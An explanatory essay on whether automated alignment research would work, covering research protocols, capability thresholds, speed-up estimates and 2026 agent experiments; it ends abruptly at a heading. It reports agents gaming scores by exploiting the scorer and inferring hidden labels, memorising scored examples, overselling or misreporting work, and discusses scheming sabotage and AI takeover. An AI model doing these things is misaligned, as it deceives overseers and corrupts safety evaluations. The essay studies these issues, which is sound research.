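# Would automated alignment research work when it is needed, and how could we tell before relying on it?

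## What is an automated alignment protocol, and what would it mean for one to work?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Researchers train models to be honest, write tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and look inside models for signs of what drives their answers. Many AI developers plan to give a growing share of this research to research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and report results with little human help. An automated alignment protocol is a procedure that specifies what each agent does, who or what judges the agents' output, and what decision the results will inform. In a simple protocol, five agents might each propose ways to make a model more honest, a separate program might score models trained in these ways on tests the agents never saw, and a human team might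 use the scores to decide how to train the company's next model.

The case for automating alignment research rests on AI computing capacity growing faster than the number of safety researchers. The number of people working full time on technical AI safety doubled in three years, from roughly 300 in 2022 to roughly 600 in 2025. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Headcount and computing capacity are different things, but computing power now partly serves as research labour, because the leading models help to develop their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether those models can help alignment researchers in the same way.

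In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the building of more capable ones. In the other, safe access to capable systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones. Carlsmith expects disaster if the first loop accelerates while the second is still limited by slow, scarce human labour, unless developers hold back or the problem turns out to need little work. The shortage of people already affects what researchers work on. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so working on well-specified problems takes time away from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement.

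If agents did a fraction *p* of alignment research instantly and humans did the rest at the old speed, the research would go faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is twice as fast at 50 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an explainer on OpenAI's early plans, applies this to a paper that takes a hundred hours to write and one hour to check. Agents that did all the writing would speed this up about a hundredfold, and any further gain would have to come from reducing the hour a human spends checking.

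### From a proposal to daily practice

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Leike reasoned that people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one, so humans could pick the best from a very large number of machine-made proposals. Much of the later disagreement about automated alignment is over how often good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce.

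OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a programme to carry out the proposal. The company set up a team under Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, promised it 20 per cent of the computing power secured to date, and gave it four years to solve alignment for systems much smarter than people. The first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them. Ten months later, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was folding its work into other research groups.

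Laboratories kept pursuing the idea after the team ended, and they now run research agents every day. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These figures cover AI research in general, but OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and that the company cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Anthropic, a rival developer, already runs agents on alignment problems.

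### One turn of the loop

An agent that helps align AI must itself be trustworthy, which looks circular. The proposed solution is to start with a weak system that people can align using existing methods, then work up to more capable systems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats AI development as a sequence of increasingly capable agents, numbered by generation, in which each generation helps align the next.

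Suppose Agent N is in use, and its developer has concluded that it is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The developer now wants to release a more capable successor, Agent N+1. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to find ways to train the successor to behave as intended, and to collect evidence on whether the training succeeded. They write honesty tests, try to provoke misbehaviour, practise their detection methods on small models they have trained to misbehave, and read signals from inside the successor's network.

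Someone then has to combine all this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues write it as a conditional probability, P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). The assessment may be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), a risk report, a compilation of experiments or one expert's considered judgement. If it is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. Otherwise, the developer has to keep investigating or hold off on deploying it.

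Their formula leaves out some of what a developer would want to know. A system that is not scheming can still occasionally cheat on a task or do careless work, and carelessness matters a good deal if the system will next be used for safety research. Bowkis and colleagues address this with a further condition. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

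The chain works only if Agent 0 is not scheming and each step is small enough for the current agent to solve the problems of aligning the next one. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten successive assessments independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10).

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a small trial in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It got good results on the chosen tests. The trial covered the part of the loop that searches for a method, but not the assessment. Anthropic notes that such tests are only proxies, measurable stand-ins for a property nobody can measure directly.

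The division of labour between humans and agents changes with successive generations of agents. Early on, agents optimise against measures that humans chose, build test environments and monitor other models, while humans set the direction and put the assessment together. Part of the assessment may be informal, such as the surveys of a laboratory's own research staff that Bowkis and colleagues mention. Later, agents invent the measures and the research directions, and increasingly write the assessments too. Humans then act like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. This is still not a handover, in which humans stop checking the substance at all. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could match the best human experts at every part of alignment research while its safety still depended partly on human supervision.

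### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether people can supervise the loop depends on the kind of work in it. A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts agree on. Wen and colleagues gave their agents the crisp task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's error-prone labels, while recovering as much as possible of the performance that correct labels would have produced. The score runs from 0, no better than the weaker model, to 1, as good as training on correct labels. A program can compute it without human judgment.

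A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. For example, careful readers will differ on whether a borderline transcript shows a model misleading its user, and none of them could write down a complete rule for deciding. Still, people are fairly good at judging this, and their judgments can be used to train an agent to do the same.

On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically wrong, so human approval does not show that the work is correct. For example, developers may want to know how well a good score on today's honesty tests predicts what Agent N+1 will do once it has real power and nobody is watching. They cannot test this by putting the system in a position to do serious harm, so they have to infer the answer from proxies, and a whole profession can make the same mistaken inference. Bowkis and colleagues compare this to the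 aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, carried light. Combining many pieces of evidence into one probability is similarly hard to supervise, because the pieces may all depend on an assumption that no one has noticed.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the full report behind Anthropic's August results, uses the distinction to defend its choice of problem. It calls its tasks comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. That is fair for scoring fixes, but whoever chose the benchmark had to judge whether it captures the failure that people care about. Work that looks crisp often involves similar judgements. An agent that searches for misbehaviour automatically, for example, must decide which behaviours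 to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the findings.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about how much of alignment research is hard to supervise in this sense. He divides research into work where progress means a number goes up, normal science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating, and that a large supply of automated empirical work could help build tools for judging the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that empirical work is hard to supervise too, because an experiment can be sound in every detail and still leave open what it implies for a more capable system. The overall safety assessment consists largely of such implications. Their argument seems stronger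 on this point, since every assessment has to infer what the experiments imply for a more capable system, however good those experiments are.

### What counts as working, and three ways to fail

An automated alignment protocol works if, at the end of a turn, the research has produced a method good enough that the next system is actually safe to use, and the overall safety assessment is calibrated. An assessment is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often such statements turn out true. For example, among many systems that a calibrated assessor gives a 99 per cent chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 would be safe. No developer will ever release a hundred comparable systems and count how many are safe, so believing that an assessor is calibrated requires other evidence.

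Either condition can hold without the other. If the method is good but the assessment is too pessimistic, the developer delays a safe system, which is harmful if a less careful competitor is close behind. A developer with a poor method and an accurate assessment does not have a safe system but knows this.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways for the plan to fail. First, the agents may be scheming and sabotage the research. Second, the agents and humans together may fail to find a way to align Agent N+1, and know that they have failed. Most of the practical problems Carlsmith lists, such as too little time, data, staff or computing power, would probably lead to this second kind of failure, provided that the developer is honest about the result and acts on it. Third, the research and the assessment may contain serious errors that no one notices, so that people trust an unsafe system.

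An agent can make errors that go unnoticed without having bad intentions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on tasks that a program cannot easily check. An agent that does none of this could still go wrong if it learned from mistaken human feedback.

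An unnoticed error is also the hardest of the three failures to test for. When no method works, researchers can see that the scores stay poor. Testers who worry about sabotage can plant a saboteur and see whether their checks catch it. But an unnoticed error leaves the same record as success, since in both cases the scores are good, the papers are plausible and the reviewers agree. Physicists got rid of the aether because they could keep testing it and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. In alignment, the mistake may be exposed only when a deployed system does serious damage. To catch it beforehand, testers need a problem that resembles the real one and has a known answer. The real problem is whether Agent N+1 is safe, and nobody has the answer to that.

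## How capable must the AI be for its research to reduce risk?

The useful regime is the range of AI capability in which automated alignment research would noticeably lower risk and people could still rely on it safely. An agent that can only tidy code and run experiments that people have designed is too weak, because it saves researchers time but hardly changes the odds that the next system is safe. An agent far more capable than any human researcher might find the answers, but people could not follow its reasoning or stop it if its aims were wrong.

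Below the lower limit of this range, agents speed up routine tasks, but people still have to do the difficult thinking. Above the upper limit, people can no longer establish whether the agents' work is trustworthy, or contain an agent that turns out to be untrustworthy. A tight deadline raises the lower limit because agents then have to do more of the work themselves, while better tests and safeguards raise the upper limit. The lower limit may not be below the upper one, and some researchers think that no such workable range exists.

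### The least an agent must be able to do

Carlsmith sets a demanding milestone: AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after Leike's minimal viable product. He prefers this target to building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) directly, and thinks it is much easier to reach. It cannot be harder, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems that also count are presumably no harder to align.

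An AI that only matched the experts would speed up its developer's alignment research but not otherwise improve it. If human researchers could never solve the problem, that AI would probably fail too. Even then, agents much less capable than the experts could help, because their experiments might produce evidence that the problem is too hard, which would give developers and governments a reason to hold back.

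The ability an agent needs also depends on the type of work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards an aim that someone has already specified, such as finding out which training methods raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark. It requires nearly the same skills as AI research in general, so he sees little need to speed up its automation deliberately. He does not count designing the benchmark as empirical work, although researchers now do the two together and the design is often the hardest part.

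Designing benchmarks is part of conceptual research, which covers what to aim for, how to measure it and how to think about alignment. Agents will find conceptual research harder to learn because they get so little reliable feedback on their progress.

Direct work is engineering on a particular system, such as auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. Developers already automate some of this work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater who scores the answers that another model learns from. Cotton-Barratt imagines a more ambitious case, in which an AI takes part in its own training and reflects on each change before accepting it. Such an AI would need to care about being aligned and be honest with itself, and he warns that people would struggle to be confident it started out that way.

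So agents will probably be able to do useful experimental work well before they can do useful conceptual work. In the meantime, a developer can run an enormous number of experiments, but people still have to choose what the experiments measure, and a bad choice wastes or misdirects the extra labour. The overall safety assessment is mostly conceptual in Cotton-Barratt's sense, so an agent could be excellent at finding training methods and still give little help in judging whether they worked.

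### Why not wait for more capable agents?

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that a developer should hand over to AI systems only a little above the minimum capability the job requires, rather than keep scaling up to get better research. They are discussing a full handover, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building successors, managing outside risks and setting strategy.

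Their main reason is that a more capable system is more likely to be scheming. They also expect weaker systems to be easier to align in general, because people can oversee them more easily on any given task. They expect weaker systems to do less damage if someone steals or misuses them, too. They think that past some level, extra capability makes it harder to get an AI to work in good faith on tasks that nobody can check. They guess that this level is not much higher than the minimum needed for a handover, but say it depends on how training generalises.

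One proposed target is AI systems that are about as capable as top human experts in safety research, have comparable judgement, and work about as hard. Its proponents acknowledge that nobody knows what level is enough. A lower level might be, since the first systems would spend much of their time improving the alignment and judgement of the next. But the systems would have to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, during which they would learn a great deal about their own situation. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that most of the difficulty lies in getting systems to match the experts safely for even a month.

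More capable agents would also work faster, but the paper mostly dismisses this as a reason to wait. Its guess is that systems at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. Humans would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover anyway, so it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast.

That holds only if little work remains. Suppose preparation takes three months and leaves work that would take people a year. An AI that is 20 times as fast as people finishes that work in 18 days, and one that is 500 times as fast finishes in under a day, so the extra speed barely changes the total time. If 25 years of work remain, the slower AI needs 15 months and the faster one 18 days. Greenblatt and Stastny would answer that the first systems could decide whether to build a faster successor, and could in effect study the question for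 longer than people could. This is reasonable, but it makes it very important that those systems decide well.

Their argument also suggests a way to lower the level of general capability an AI needs before its safety research is useful. Developers could deliberately improve the abilities that this research requires and that companies may neglect, such as strategic judgement, philosophical reasoning and forming sound beliefs without quick feedback.

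### How much faster must the research go?

Nobody knows how much research it would take to align much more capable systems, so any calculation starts from a guess. Suppose a reckless competitor is three months away from AI that can rapidly improve itself, and before then a careful developer needs to make progress that would take a field of 1,000 human researchers between 25 and 125 years. To finish in a quarter of a year, the developer would have to do the research 100 to 500 times as fast as that field would.

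AI labour could more than supply the required speed-up if some further guesses are right. Each agent thinks 50 times as fast as a person and works day and night, which adds a factor of 3. The developer runs 100,000 agents in place of the 1,000 researchers, which speeds the work up by 10 to 20 times rather than 100, because large groups duplicate effort and wait for one another's results. Multiplied together, these factors give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times.

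The factor of 3 is sensible, since a week has 168 hours and a hard-working researcher might work 56 of them. Replacing 50 with the 30 that Greenblatt and Stastny suggest still gives 900 to 1,800. The multiplication is less reliable, because it assumes that every part of research is equally easy to accelerate. Thinking faster does not shorten a training run that takes a week, and 100,000 agents with ideas to test would compete for the same chips. It also assumes that each agent is as good as the researcher it replaces. Even a very large number of agents below the lower edge may make very little progress on conceptual work.

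Human involvement sets a stricter limit. The earlier formula assumed that agents work instantly. If they work *s* times as fast as people, and people must still do a share *h* of the work (measured by how long it would take people), Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which can never exceed 1/*h*.

| Share of work left to people | Highest possible speed-up | Shortest time for 25 years of work | Shortest time for 125 years of work |
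|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 15 months | 6 years 3 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 0.2% | 500 times | 18 days | 3 months |

For research to go 100 times as fast, people must do less than 1 per cent of the work. One per cent of 25 years' work would take them three months, which is all the time available. If agents do everything else 1,500 times as fast, people can do at most about 0.9 per cent of the work in the easier case and about 0.13 per cent in the harder one.

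Checking is the part of research most likely to stay at human speed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validation as the new bottleneck in science now that agents can propose hypotheses and design experiments. If people take a twentieth as long to understand a result well enough to trust it as they would have taken to produce it, research in which humans check everything can go at most 20 times as fast.

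Reaching 100 times would therefore require something close to a handover. If the true requirement is 10 times, people could do up to a tenth of the work, and a supervised programme might be enough. The case for an early handover depends heavily on this figure, and the range of 100 to 500 comes from a guess about the size of the problem.

### The objection that no useful regime exists

Some critics think that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building a weak, safe system does not stop a less careful developer from building a lethal one a few months later. He therefore thinks somebody must use AI for a "pivotal" task that would prevent this. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. If people could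 already do such a task, they would not need the AI, so the AI must work out things that people do not know. But then people would not know enough to check its plan. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that is safe only because it is weak could not perform a pivotal task.

This argument is about a single decisive act. Research is different because people can test many of its results on small models before anything depends on them. But Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to research in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and that one that surpassed humanity's geniuses would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy".

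Josh Clymer quotes that passage in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (September 2025) and replies that no genius is necessary. He thinks it would be enough to have agents that people can trust with machine-learning research tasks that take a human expert a year. Those agents would build a successor that people could trust with two-year tasks, and so on, so no system would have to align one vastly more capable than itself. Many one-year agents might work together to grade a single two-year agent. They might also train it on hard forecasting questions from the past, using answers they had but kept hidden from it.

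Clymer relies on quantity as well. He imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed. They would do the work of 100,000 people, about 170 times the number who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. In three months, though, each copy would get only two and a half years of continuous thought. Clymer grants that this could be a serious limit if the important ideas have to build on one another.

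A commenter on the post objected that Clymer had assumed the hard part, a trustworthy first agent. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where a program can often catch the cheating, and asked who would notice if a change to a model made it better at evading oversight rather than more obedient. Clymer answered that people do have to align some system themselves, but that it need not be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. He asked why an agent trained to follow instructions on one-year research tasks should stop following them on similar ones. His argument is strong when the new tasks really are similar, but weaker for a task like "make your successor trustworthy" if the agent learned from tasks that people could grade and nobody can grade this one.

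Joe Rogero puts the objection another way in the title of an October 2025 post, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. Greenblatt and Stastny could accept this, because in a full handover as they define it, people would be in trouble if the AI were seriously misaligned. They are looking for an AI that could do great harm but is not motivated to, at a level of capability where people can still find out what its motives are. If that is possible, people can rely on an AI that they could no longer contain.

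Carlsmith gives a reason to think that AI will become capable enough in time. An AI able to take control from humans would probably also be capable of expert-level alignment research, not least because it would eventually have to align its own successors. So for at least some period before a disaster, someone would have AI systems capable of the research, though they might not be able to get it from those systems safely. Carlsmith reports a view that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would be scheming by default. He is not convinced, partly because an agent could do limited, short-term research tasks without having long-term goals.

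Greenblatt and Stastny are less sure that AI systems could fully automate safety research before they could take over. They think the reverse order is unlikely but possible. They also worry that the minimum capability needed for useful research may be extreme. Alignment research offers little data, so an AI might have to learn from it as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become vastly superhuman in many fields. This would matter less if such efficient learning took so much computing power that developers could use it only occasionally.

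Even if a useful regime exists, AI development might pass through it quickly. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. In *The Problem* (2025), its introduction to the risk, MIRI also expects AI not to stay at the human level for long. One reader replied in a comment that if roughly human-level systems exist for several years first, the world that builds superhuman ones will be crucially different from today's, because it will have those systems to help. Go has exact rules and a winner that can be determined automatically, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at research that has no clear score. Developers also have some control over how long the useful period lasts, because they can stop scaling for a while.

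The objection is a serious problem for the hope that an AI could finish the whole job while being too weak to do harm. It applies much less to supervised agents that do part of the job, or to the gradual sequence that Clymer describes, provided that the first agent in the sequence is trustworthy.

### Would developers spend the labour on alignment?

Capable agents reduce risk only if someone assigns them to alignment research. AI companies already employ thousands of intelligent people, but only a small minority work on alignment. A company that divided its agents the same way would put most of the new labour into making AI more capable, and its managers could always justify this by saying that a competitor was a few months behind.

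A small share might still be a lot of labour. If the developer in the earlier calculation gave alignment 5 per cent of its 100,000 agents, the same guesses would yield a speed-up of roughly 340 to 430 times, enough for the easier case but not the harder one. The other 95,000 agents would meanwhile be building stronger systems, which would make the alignment problem harder and leave less time to solve it. Greenblatt and Stastny say that keeping AI systems trustworthy could take a negligible amount of effort compared with making them more capable, or as much as ten times the effort. A 5 per cent share would give alignment one-nineteenth of the labour that goes into capabilities.

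They also expect companies to be biased towards further scaling, and possibly to use safety as an excuse, because handing over to an existing system feels more frightening than building a stronger one. Carlsmith has no clever remedy for a shortage of time, computing power or attention from a company's leaders. He argues that developers would need to hold back on capabilities even if they automated alignment research.

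*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic complaint that companies do not know how hard the problem is and plan to solve it with a method nobody has ever used. The best defence of the plan, according to the essay, is that some other company would otherwise build superintelligence with even worse techniques. That might justify relying on automated research as the least bad choice, but it does not make the research more likely to succeed.

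### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

Agents had transformed programming by mid-2026, according to Google DeepMind, but people are still involved in most steps of ordinary AI development. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives Google DeepMind's internal figures up to September. AI made 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote central parts.

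People may still have done much less than 88 per cent of the work. If the human part of each such change took 5 per cent of the time the whole change once took, *h* would be about 4.4 per cent and the highest possible speed-up about 23 times. If it took 1 per cent, the limit would be about 114 times. The published figures count how often people step in but not how long they spend, so they are compatible with either. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI systems' help in building their successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The figures are compatible with that view too, because agents can speed up research a good deal while people continue to direct it.

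Today's agents are probably above the lower edge for experiments with a clear score and for some direct work, such as checking training data. They have not reached Carlsmith's milestone, which covers every task in alignment research, including deciding what to measure and what the results imply. Researchers have begun to test that kind of judgement separately. Success in mathematics would be weak evidence of such judgement, because agents can use a proof checker to find out whether a proof is right.

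## What have automated researchers achieved on problems that can be scored?

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which research agents worked on alignment problems that a program could score. In the April experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's judgements. In the August experiment, they looked for training methods that would remove known faults, such as deception and flattery, from existing models. The agents beat the human results in both, but their methods did not always work as well elsewhere.

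### Learning from a weaker teacher

People will eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision simulates this by training a strong model, the student, on the error-prone labels of a weak model, the teacher. If the student only imitates its teacher, it ends up no better. But it may already know a lot about the task from its earlier training, and then even unreliable labels can be enough to show it what people want.

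The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that answers 75 per cent correctly has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. A student with a PGR of 1 would still get one question in five wrong, because it would only have matched the 80 per cent ceiling.

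Computing the ceiling requires correct labels, so researchers can score a method only on problems with known answers. A developer could use the method to supervise a system whose answers nobody can check, but could not compute the method's score in that case.

Wen and colleagues chose two small open models, so that each training run took less than two hours. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Half of the test data came from the same collections as the training data and half from different ones. Wen and colleagues held back two other tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct, to test whether the methods also worked on them.

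Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. They thought of methods, wrote the code, trained students and posted what they learned on a shared forum. They could send their predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score, but their workspaces did not contain the correct labels.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data or using signals from inside the network. When Wen and colleagues left the suggestions out, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also reduced progress, because it made agents start full training runs before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea.

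For comparison, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6 per cent accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent.

The agents worked longer than the two people, who would have spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, if they worked eight hours a day for seven days. The people were also tuning old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But the case for automated research depends on agents being numerous and cheap, and these cost only $22 an hour, so their extra hours are part of the result.

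Agents succeeded with several ideas that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, trained the student model on only half the examples. It chose the examples whose labels best fitted how similar the texts were to the student model, for instance because similar texts had the same label. Wen and colleagues found this method strange but could follow it, and they say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with those solutions would have. This supports Leike's view that people can recognise good ideas more easily than they can produce them, at least when a program has already scored the ideas.

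### New data and a production model

Wen and colleagues hid the answers, but the agents could make unlimited submissions and use the scores to guide their search. The agents also worked out some of the correct labels from changes in the score. The score of 0.97 thus does not come from a held-out test, which is one that the agents never saw or optimised against. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the best methods to the mathematics and code tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves.

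The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements from before training, which were much poorer on code.

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data about which chat answers people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. In its April summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the original task. The published trial therefore does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

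The method compares each of the teacher's labels with the student's own leaning, estimates which labels are probably wrong, and corrects them. In the production data those leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect their measurement was at fault, because they only had the model choose between two answers immediately, without reasoning first. They may be right, and one failed attempt is weak evidence against the whole approach, but the April methods still have no demonstrated benefit in a production model.

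### How agents gamed the score

Agents sometimes raised the score without making progress on weak-to-strong supervision. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others exploited the scoring system, for example by selecting runs that scored well by chance.

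None of the authors had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data. When they blocked some, agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

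Wen and colleagues wanted to learn how a weak teacher can train a strong student, so running a program to find out whether it works was a failure here, though it is otherwise a good method. A score for correct answers does not depend on how they were found.

Researchers usually check for shortcuts by testing a method on data from a different source, where a shortcut should stop working. Some of the agents' tricks on mathematics and code passed such tests. The new mathematics problems came from a different collection and the new code problems were harder, but the patterns the agents exploited evidently held there too. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several kinds of data and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

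How much an agent games a score also depends on the agent. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two leading agents that, given the same instructions and no supervision, each built a program for processing recordings of Quran recitation. One tried to write a program that would work generally, even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples that determined its score. Each agent behaved consistently across all its runs, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the one more likely to cheat.

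When the instructions included a paragraph disclosing that there would also be a held-out test, the memorising stopped and the large difference in scores disappeared. This remedy is easy to apply, and the experiment is useful evidence from outside Anthropic. But telling agents about the test would not stop them from using a shortcut that also works on the held-out data, as some of the mathematics and code tricks did.

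### Ten failures that already have tests

The August experiment was closer to the work of making a model safe to release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. A3, an earlier agent for fixing safety failures, appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in March.

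Chen and colleagues have revised two of their claims, and both now fit the experiment better. In the title they first published, they claimed that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which people have already described and built tests for. They also now write that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance determine whether a fix works, where they previously wrote that an "objective benchmark" does.

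| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | A new dataset in which the user pushes back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
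| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain a needless advantage | New games from the same collection |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
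| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents shared their results and could copy and extend one another's code.

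An agent could see its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the results using a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so an agent could not get a good score by fixing a behaviour in one setting and neglecting the others. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 per cent, but the geometric mean is 43 per cent. If the score on the third benchmark does not improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

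Chen and colleagues also tested agents without this rule. Agents that optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, their method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 per cent on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved their scores on it, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks they had not seen.

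According to Anthropic's August summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap when each failure had several benchmarks. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. That test was much more demanding for some failures than for others. An agent working on prompt injection faced a new kind of task, while one working on power seeking faced more games from a collection it had already optimised against.

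### What the fixes did outside the benchmarks

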